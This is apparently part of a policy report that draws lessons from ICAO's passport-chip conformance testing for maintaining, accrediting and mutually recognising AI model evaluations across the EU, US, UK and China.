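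### The plan to make the tests ISO standards

WG 3 has been trying since 2006 to settle which tests should belong to ISO. Its first idea was for ISO to publish each test's method, such as how to bend a passport and measure the damage, and for ICAO to decide in Doc 9303 how much damage was acceptable. ICAO's *Report on Test Methodology Being Developed for MRTDs and e-MRTDs* (2008) describes a revised plan, in which ICAO would submit its finished test documents to a five-month ISO ballot and the task force would maintain the ISO versions from then on.

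In May 2014 the advisory group endorsed further work on turning the chip and reader tests into ISO/IEC 18745-3 and 18745-4. Two years later Protocolbench reported that the plan had been cancelled "due to political reasons", without saying what they were. The durability and radio tests went ahead and became parts 1 and 2 of the same standard. ISO/IEC published the second edition of part 2 in 2021.

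Money and control are two possible reasons, though both are guesses. ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on Machine Readable Travel Documents Twenty-Second Meeting Report* (2014) notes that anyone could download Doc 9303 and ICAO's technical reports for free, while ISO's test standards were not free. The advisory group agreed that the convener of WG 3 should ask ISO to make an exception. If ISO refused, the move would have made states and manufacturers pay for tests they had been getting for free. Control may also have mattered because national standards institutes vote on ISO standards, so ICAO would no longer have had the last word.

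The plan has since been revived in a different form. In slides from 2024, Rajeshkumar proposed converting the two existing ISO standards into ICAO reports, then sending all the parts through ISO's fast-track procedure. WG 3 was already using that procedure, with an eight-week ballot, for Doc 9303. ICAO's text would be the original and ISO's a copy, so the price of the ISO version would matter much less. In November 2025 the advisory group approved new versions of the chip and reader tests as ICAO reports, so ICAO was still their publisher after the plan's revival.

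The maintainer of an AI test suite should decide who will own it and what it will cost before anyone contributes text. A paywall would be a nuisance to a large developer, but it could stop a small evaluator or a poorer country from using the suite.

### What the passport arrangement can teach

A single national agency can start the work, but an institute that wrote AI tests today would often have to write the requirements as well. Germany's BSI could base its passport chip tests on specifications that ICAO had already adopted and other states had accepted.

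In 2014 New Zealand's representative asked whether the reader tests would measure how quickly a reader works, since slow readers cause queues. The convener said no, because there was no speed requirement. This was the right answer, but the test writers did not always apply the same principle. Some of their other tests had no basis in Doc 9303, and the advisory group's 2025 report calls this "an anomaly". These tests included the rule on encoding errors that the organisers of the Sydney and Singapore trials disagreed with. Because nobody had written the requirement, a technical task force had in effect decided what a border officer would see.

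ICAO endorsed its reader tests in 2014 and approved work on the missing requirements eleven years later, in 2025. If a treaty organisation with a mature standard can take that long, an AI suite is likely to have the same trouble from the start.

The passport tests also depend on experts whose employers have an interest in the outcome. For the Sydney trial in 2024, Andy Hing of Auctorizium created the sample files, the deliberately faulty files and the reference reader. Auctorizium's chief executive, Rajeshkumar, is the convener of WG 3. A specialist from HID Global helped check the files, and others from secunet and a test laboratory advised on the testing. Few people outside such companies could have done this work. There is no sign that anyone misused their position, but whoever writes the reference data knows it before any competitor does.

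Public agencies can have interests too. In 2014 the advisory group learned that a patent applied to some of the specifications in a report on PACE, and asked ICAO's secretariat to request a release letter from BSI. Switzerland and New Zealand had misgivings about accepting the patent declaration at that stage. The maintainer of an AI test suite should accept code and test items only after their contributors have licensed them to everyone.

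The maintainers of an AI suite could also publish who asked for each change, what changed and why. ICAO's log records that IDEMIA and Veridos commented, but not which tests changed as a result. The maintainers could also require an organisation with no stake in the proposal to run a new test before the test counts.

### Seven criteria for an AI maintainer

Experience with passport chips suggests judging the candidates by their authority over the standard, technical skill, independence, speed, funding, ability to keep secrets and breadth of membership. In AI policy, independence usually means independence from developers, but government institutes and private testing organisations would also have an interest in easy tests, because a suite that tests evaluators would apply to them.

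The ratings below are rough judgements. The first row is there for comparison.

| Candidate | Authority | Skill | Independence | Speed | Funding | Secrets | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO with WG 3 (passports) | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | Not needed | High |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | High in the EU | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
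| International Network | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| One institute, such as CAISI or AISI | Low abroad | High | Medium | High | High | High | Low |
| MLCommons | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Frontier Model Forum | Low | High | Low | High | High | Medium | Low |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Low | High | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Proposed EU task force | High in the EU | Medium | High | Medium | Unknown | Medium | Low |

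### Standards committees

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, belongs to the same joint committee as SC 17, so it could copy the passport arrangement without new procedures. It also has the broadest membership on the list, including both the United States and China. The main objection is that it is slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, by which time most tests of what models can do would be obsolete. Record formats and scoring rules change slowly enough for SC 42, especially if somebody brings a nearly finished text, as Germany did in Paris. NIST's "Zero Draft" project takes a similar approach to speeding up AI standards.

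JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards that can carry legal weight. Once the EU has formally cited one of them, a company that follows it can benefit from a legal presumption that it complies with the corresponding part of the EU's AI Act. However, most of the committee's work concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, rather than the general-purpose models that safety institutes test. The work is also late. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* that the European bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to get the standards out by late 2026. Countries outside Europe would have little say in the text of the standards.

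### Government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the best claim to maintain the requirements, because its members wrote the guidance that a suite would start from and have experience testing together. Its weakness is that it cannot require even its own members to follow what it publishes.

Passport meetings are not much larger than the Network, which has ten members. When the advisory group endorsed the reader tests in 2014, its members and advisers came from ten states, with observers from nine more. In November 2025, 26 of ICAO's 193 member states took part in the meeting. The important difference is that the absent states still belonged to ICAO and could send comments or nominate somebody next time, which a state outside the Network has no right to do.

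A single institute could move faster. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. It has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site. Britain's AISI also tests frontier models. Both can hire specialists and handle dangerous material, and either could take the role that BSI had for passports.

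Other governments might reasonably hesitate to let one government maintain the tests permanently. NIST has promised to advocate for American interests in the Network. The American and British governments both renamed their institutes in 2025, which suggests that a national body's priorities can change quickly. The American testing agreements are also voluntary, so developers might be less willing to give access to an institute that published unwelcome tests.

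### Industry and evaluators

Through its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons already does much of what a maintainer would need to do, including guarding secret prompts. But its members include companies whose models it grades. It also has no authority over regulators, though a government could give it some by citing its tests.

Several large developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which has published reports on subjects such as managing cyber risks. Its members know their models better than anyone and could easily pay to maintain the suite. But they also evaluate those models, so if they controlled the suite, they would set the tests that their own evaluations have to pass. They would be more useful as contributors who report faults and supply examples, as passport manufacturers do.

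The AI Evaluator Forum has a better record on independence from developers, and its AEF-1 standard covers that subject. But its members would be among the first to take the tests. Christoph points out that there are few qualified evaluators, so it may be hard to find competent test writers who do not work for an organisation under test. Barring everyone who does would leave the suite to people who have never run a serious evaluation. It would be more practical to let evaluators from these organisations write tests and have someone else decide disputed cases.

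### An EU task force

Researchers at the think tank RAND have proposed a dedicated EU task force on evaluation standards for general-purpose AI. Christoph lists its four aims as internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three are already in Europe's Code of Practice. Christoph uses "portability" to mean that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the result of an evaluation and decide whether it was good enough without commissioning another evaluation.

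The case for the task force is that Europe has an immediate use for it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Its officials will have to compare the reports they receive, whether or not anyone has agreed on a method. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a common template for the results before enforcement began, and to start work on a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

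Like other regional bodies, the proposed one might not be accepted outside its region, and the shortage of evaluators would affect it as much as anyone. Christoph expects companies worldwide to follow the European requirements if this costs them less than satisfying each country separately, even where governments have not formally adopted them. But the countries whose acceptance would matter most are those with ambitions in AI, and Christoph concedes that they may prefer their own system, even an expensive one, because it builds local skills.

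### China

China belongs to ICAO, so its absence was never a problem for the passport tests. But China is not a member of the Network, so a suite that the Network controlled would start without one of the two countries that develop the most advanced models.

China has gone further than the Network in setting numerical requirements. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. These requirements are specific enough for a conformance test. But the unacceptable answers include political statements that other countries protect as free speech, so the questions themselves are very unlikely to become an international standard.

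China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance favours standards from ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. China has taken part in SC 42 from the start, and the subcommittee held its first plenary in Beijing in 2018, so SC 42 is the obvious place to involve China in the parts of a suite that can be public. Tests of arithmetic and record formats reveal nothing sensitive, and Chinese developers have relevant experience. For example, Moonshot AI's test for hosting companies is one of the few AI conformance tests with a published pass mark.

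American and Chinese institutes are unlikely to share secret questions about weapons or cyberattacks, and it is hard to imagine a single maintainer that both would trust with them. Each side could keep its own secret items and still use the same public tests to check its evaluators' scoring.

### Dividing the work

No candidate is strong on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work, as ICAO and ISO did. The table shows one way to do this.

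| Task | Passports | Possible arrangement for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own the requirements | ICAO | The Network |
| Supply a first draft | Germany, later joined by France | NIST or AISI |
| Write and repair the tests | A task force of WG 3 | A task force open to evaluators, developers and laboratories, with some paid staff |
| Keep secret samples | Nobody, since the tests are public | Two or three institutes |
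| Turn stable parts into an international standard | ISO | SC 42 |

The Network would decide what an evaluator must do, such as count refusals as wrong answers. The task force would write the test and maintain the code. If the test conflicted with the requirement, the requirement would prevail, which is also the rule for the Model Context Protocol.

Dividing the work this way can fail if the owner neglects its part, as the reader tests showed. The task force should therefore label any test without a written requirement as a trial and leave it out of the verdict. The Network could promise to answer questions about unclear requirements within, say, 60 days. Without a deadline, the programmers would probably answer the questions themselves, because they have to write the code either way.

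The owner also cannot approve every set of tasks. ICAO's advisory group met in October 2023 and November 2025, and its next meeting is due in June 2027. WG 3 met twice in 2024. If each set of AI tasks lasts about six months, a body that met as rarely as the advisory group would miss three or four complete sets between meetings. The Network should approve the rules for making tasks, let the task force release each set under those rules, and keep the right to withdraw a set afterwards.

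Volunteers can comment on drafts but cannot be expected to deliver new tasks twice a year alongside their normal jobs. One engineer from each of the Network's members would give the task force ten people. Developers could pay into a common fund, as long as paying did not give them a vote on disputed tests.

There are two serious alternatives. The first is for a public owner to hire MLCommons to maintain the code, which would save the time of building a new organisation. The contract would have to keep the code open and let the owner move it elsewhere, or MLCommons would soon be impossible to replace. The second is for the AI Office to own the requirements and RAND's proposed task force to maintain the tests. This arrangement would have more legal force than anything the Network can offer, but only in Europe.

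The European version is probably the better choice if the Network's members cannot agree to replace "should" with "shall". The EU, as a member of the Network, could later hand over tests that had worked well, as BSI did with its reader tests. This would be much easier if the test writers put requirements found only in European law in a separate profile from the start.

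## Getting a result accepted in another country

No foreign authority has to accept a test result, however good the tests are. Officers in Lisbon accept Australian passports every day, but laboratory testing has little to do with it. States have legal duties about what a passport must contain and almost no legal duty to prove that their passports comply.

### What the law requires of passports

*Council Regulation (EC) No 2252/2004* (2004) is the main European law and applies directly in the participating member states. It requires passports to have a chip with a facial image and two fingerprints. Children under 12 do not have to give fingerprints, and temporary passports valid for a year or less are exempt. The annex mostly sets rules for the paper booklet, including its watermarks, inks and how the photograph is fixed to the page. The Council of the European Union left the technical details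 of the chip to the Commission, which may keep them secret to hinder forgers.

Chareau and colleagues explain that the Commission set those details in two decisions, one on the facial image (28 February 2005) and one on the protection of fingerprints (28 June 2006). Member states had 18 months to comply with the first and 36 months to comply with the second, so the deadlines fell in August 2006 and June 2009.

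The regulation's articles do not require a member state to send its passports to a laboratory or obtain a certificate. The Commission's Joint Research Centre helps verify that states have implemented the physical and electronic features correctly. This help evidently lapsed for a time, since an official text on EU Monitor describes its resumption as essential. European lawmakers were stricter about driving licences with a chip, which they required to go through an EU type-approval procedure, according to the regulation reproduced on Lexploria, a legal database.

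Outside the EU, the legal basis is weaker. States must follow the standards in Annex 9 to the Chicago Convention or notify ICAO that they differ. ICAO's Council never adopted Doc 9303 as such a standard, so its specifications don't create even that obligation on their own, although some Annex 9 standards require states to follow parts of it. In a working paper, ICAO (2026) describes compliance as "de facto enforced through acceptance at borders".

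ICAO also runs security audits of states, which it says cover 23 of the standards in Annex 9. States have to show that they comply with some aspects of Doc 9303, but according to the working paper, auditors find this "extremely challenging" to determine. This is unsurprising, because a visit to a passport office does not reveal whether the chips encode a public key correctly.

### Weaker duties for readers

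ICAO's rules require less of passport readers than of passports. A state that checks chips must be able to decode the new facial image format, but a state may choose not to check chips. ICAO only recommends joining the Public Key Directory and using its certificates. The half of the readers in London that missed a wrong certificate may therefore not have violated any international rule.

The EU is stricter. A 2017 amendment to the Schengen Borders Code, its law on border checks, requires officers to verify chip data with the full chain of certificates, unless this is technically impossible or a foreign state's certificates are unavailable. The amendment does not require anyone to have the passport reader tested.

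| Source of the duty | Issuing a passport | Reading a passport |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's Annex 9 | States that issue chips must stop using the old access method by 2028 | States that check chips must support the new facial image format |
| EU law | Chip, facial image and fingerprints are compulsory | Officers must verify chip data, with exceptions |
| Laboratory tests | Voluntary unless a contract requires them | Voluntary unless a contract requires them |
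| BSI certificate | Available on application | Available on application |

The buyer can make the tests compulsory. ICAO advises states to write its testing requirements into their contracts with passport manufacturers and to deal directly with the laboratory rather than through the manufacturer. A buyer can also use another country's tests without waiting for a treaty. The Dutch government published a report by the German laboratory CETECOM (2008) that is based on test cases from BSI's guideline. Governments that buy AI services could likewise require an evaluation by a certified evaluator long before any law does.

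### How ICAO plans to recognise laboratories

States have increasingly asked ICAO to confirm officially that their passports comply with Doc 9303, and it still has no programme for doing so. Its working group first proposed one in 2011. Under that early plan, ICAO would have accredited laboratories purely on the advice of member states. The current plan relies on independent accreditation instead, and a laboratory has to meet three conditions:

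- It holds accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025.
- Its accreditation names the particular Doc 9303 tests it wants to run.
- It has done well in a comparison with other laboratories, using reference passports that ICAO's programme will supply.

The first condition lets ICAO rely on an existing system. National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany and UKAS in Britain, examine laboratories and have signed an arrangement to recognise one another's work. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run that arrangement since January 2026. A state that knows nothing about a foreign laboratory can therefore trust the body that accredited it.

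Under the plan, a steering committee of perhaps five or seven states would recognise the laboratories and review test results. A state whose passport passed a test could get a letter from ICAO naming that test. ICAO would accept no liability, and the laboratory would take full legal responsibility for its results. When one state suggested certifying manufacturers instead, the secretariat replied that a test is a snapshot in time and ICAO could not give a manufacturer blanket approval. According to ICAO's *Facilitation Panel (FALP) Fourteenth Meeting Report* (2026), the panel endorsed the plan in April 2026 and stressed that participation would be voluntary.

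The plan has two weaknesses that an AI scheme should avoid. A state does not have to share a failed test, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country without a letter failed or never applied. The committee may also temporarily recognise tests outside a laboratory's accreditation, on evidence that can include customer testimonials. This exception would be tempting in an AI scheme, because at the start almost no evaluator would have the right accreditation.

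Otherwise the plan suits AI well. An AI evaluator is a kind of testing laboratory, so an accreditation body could examine it under ISO/IEC 17025. That standard covers competence and impartiality in general but does not explain how to evaluate a language model. A conformance suite could fill that gap with named tests for the accreditation to cover and reference samples for comparing evaluators.

The accreditation timetable would have to change. Accreditation can last up to five years, with a monitoring visit about every 15 months. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they would grow about 18-fold between two visits. An evaluator's record-keeping might still be sound after that, but its skill at getting the best performance out of a model might not be.

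A group of European authorities already accept one another's product security certificates under a mutual recognition agreement known as SOG-IS. The certificates are based on an international method called Common Criteria. *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), from the digital security industry association Eurosmart, describes the plan to turn the agreement into an EU scheme with more monitoring of certified products. A certificate would then show that a product still meets the criteria, not only that it met them when tested. AI needs such monitoring even more, because a developer can change a hosted model overnight without changing its name.

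### Why issuers conform and AI developers might not

A passport that foreign officers reject fails at its main purpose, and the citizens stuck at the border will complain to their own state's passport office. An AI model, by contrast, works the same whether or not anyone abroad recognises its evaluation, so a developer who ignores a foreign evaluation standard loses nothing unless a government attaches a consequence to doing so.

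This objection to the whole comparison is serious, but it overstates how naturally states came to agree on the chip. A passport with an unreadable chip stays valid, so its holder usually suffers only a delay. Much of the pressure to adopt chips came from the United States, a large country that many people wanted to visit. The Register (2008) traces the EU's chip passport project to American pressure after the attacks of September 2001. The EU's deadline for adding the facial image was 28 August 2006, and CardLogix's *New secure biometric passports in the EU strengthen security and data protection* links passports issued after that date to continued visa-free travel to the United States for citizens of visa waiver countries.

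Market access could do the same for AI. The EU has 450 million consumers, and the AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models or require them to withdraw a model from the market. A developer that already has to produce an evaluation for the EU would prefer one that Japan and Australia also accept. Christoph expects that without a common structure, the developer would have to prepare five different packages.

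This reply has limits. A developer can keep its strongest model for internal use, where no importing country has any leverage, or delay its launch in Europe. Once the parameters of an open-weight model are public, anyone can download them. A regulator may also hesitate to block a product that millions of its citizens use.

If the AI Office accepts two evaluators equally, a developer seeking market access also has a reason to hire the one that finds fewer problems, even if it is less accurate. A passport office gains less from a lenient laboratory, because passport readers abroad will still have trouble with a faulty chip. The AI Office could reduce this incentive by choosing the evaluator itself and making the developer pay, much as ICAO wants states rather than manufacturers to choose the laboratory.

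### Certifying countries instead of evaluators

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a worldwide system that ties market access to certification. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, for meeting international oversight standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which monitors countries' controls on money laundering.

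Inspectors would examine a country's regulator, so they would not need to handle dangerous test items or a developer's secrets. Each government would apply the rules to its own companies, which it can compel to cooperate. One certificate could cover every developer in the country.

ICAO's audits show that inspecting a state can reveal little about its products. A country might have an excellent AI law but evaluators who can't calculate pass@5. A certificate for a jurisdiction would therefore need to be backed by tests of its evaluators, and a conformance suite could provide some of those tests.

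The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car, and customs officers have no test to tell them apart. The power of the countries that produce AI is probably a bigger obstacle. States can shut out a small country with poor oversight without much harm to themselves, but most of the strongest AI models come from the United States and China. A ban on either country's AI would hurt the state that imposed it and invite retaliation.

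The proposal also depends on agreement about minimum standards, which is still a long way off. Recognising individual evaluators is a more modest step, and states could start with a few willing partners.

Countries would not need identical laws to accept each other's results. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) lists harmonisation, standardisation, reciprocity and cooperation as ways to make legal systems work together. It describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented rules and uniform ones. Its case studies from Britain, China, Singapore and South Korea cover self-driving vehicles, education and data flows, so they do not show whether this would work for evaluations of the most capable models.

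In Christoph's even narrower version, regulators would agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report, and each country would apply its own safety threshold. This way, regulators would not need to negotiate how much risk is acceptable, and a test suite could check most of the required contents.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most developed rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools", but few such protocols exist so far. The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety and security framework, evaluate the model before release, send the AI Office a report on it, and report serious incidents.

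Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not must still comply and show this in some other way. Neither text obliges the AI Office to accept a particular evaluator's result. The Act lets foreign bodies assess "high-risk" AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this does not cover evaluations of general-purpose models.

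The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in ways that matter for foreign results.

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It does name independent verification organisations, as do laws in some states, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026). Fathom campaigns for such organisations and wants them to be interoperable across countries.
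- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. An official who has to approve a model would have a practical reason to read a good foreign evaluation.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. With its own staff on the premises, the government would probably have less use for foreign results.

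Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The part on independent checks could eventually include mutual recognition, but so far the compact is a proposal for principles.

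There seems to be no agreement yet under which one government accepts another's evaluations of frontier models, and no accreditation scheme designed for the organisations that carry them out. A Singaporean evaluator that wanted its results accepted abroad would have to persuade each country's regulator separately.

### An American model, a Singaporean evaluator and a European regulator

Suppose an American developer sells a model in the EU and hires an evaluator in Singapore to test whether the model can break into company networks. The model succeeds at 36 of the evaluator's 300 tasks, or 12 per cent. The AI Office would need answers to nine questions before relying on that figure.

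| What the AI Office needs to know | What a conformance suite could supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that Europeans use? | A check that the log names an exact version and its safeguards | The developer's confirmation that it serves the same version in Europe |
| Is the evaluator competent? | Its results on scripted stand-ins, sample transcripts and models with hidden behaviours | Accreditation, with visits by an assessor |
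| Is it independent? | Nothing | Disclosure of owners, contracts and payments |
| Did it try hard enough? | A check that the record covers access, prompts, tools and limits | An expert's opinion on whether a better attempt would have succeeded more often |
| Is the score right? | Recalculation from the marks, and tests of the grader | A sample of answers marked again by hand |
| Did it disclose every run? | Nothing | A register in which evaluators enter runs before they start |
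| Did it test the relevant risks? | A check that the report lists the hazards covered | A comparison with the risks named in the Code |
| Is the result still current? | A check of the test date and the version of the tasks | Notice from the developer of any later change |
| Can the AI Office check the work? | A log in a format that its software can read | A right to see the logs and, in confidence, the tasks |

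The suite contributes to seven of the nine answers but settles none of them alone. It comes closest to settling the score. The AI Office's software could recalculate the 12 per cent score in seconds, and its staff could then re-mark a random sample of the 300 task answers. If 15 of the 300 marks are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one wrong mark. This takes far less work than running all 300 tasks again, but it would not reveal that the evaluator had used poor prompts throughout.

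The fourth question matters most for safety, because a careless evaluator will make a dangerous model look harmless. A certificate based on tests with models that have hidden behaviours would be some evidence of the evaluator's skill, but breaking into a network takes different skills from finding that a model flatters its users. The AI Office would need its own specialist to read some of the logs, or it could give a second evaluator a week to try to beat the 12 per cent.

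The AI Office has no legal authority over an evaluator in Singapore whose only client is American, but it has authority over a developer that sells in Europe. The Office could therefore require the developer's contract with the evaluator to let European officials see the logs and question the staff. The developer should also remain responsible for errors in what it submits, even if the evaluator made them. Otherwise it would have a reason to hire an evaluator with few assets and no reputation to lose.

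If the AI Office rejects the result, it should tell the developer which of the nine answers was inadequate, because a missing version number may take an afternoon to correct, while undisclosed runs could mean starting the evaluation again. If the Office accepts the result, it still has to decide whether 12 per cent is too high. A regulator in Tokyo could accept the same report and decide differently, since Japanese companies may have better defences or Japanese law may tolerate more risk.
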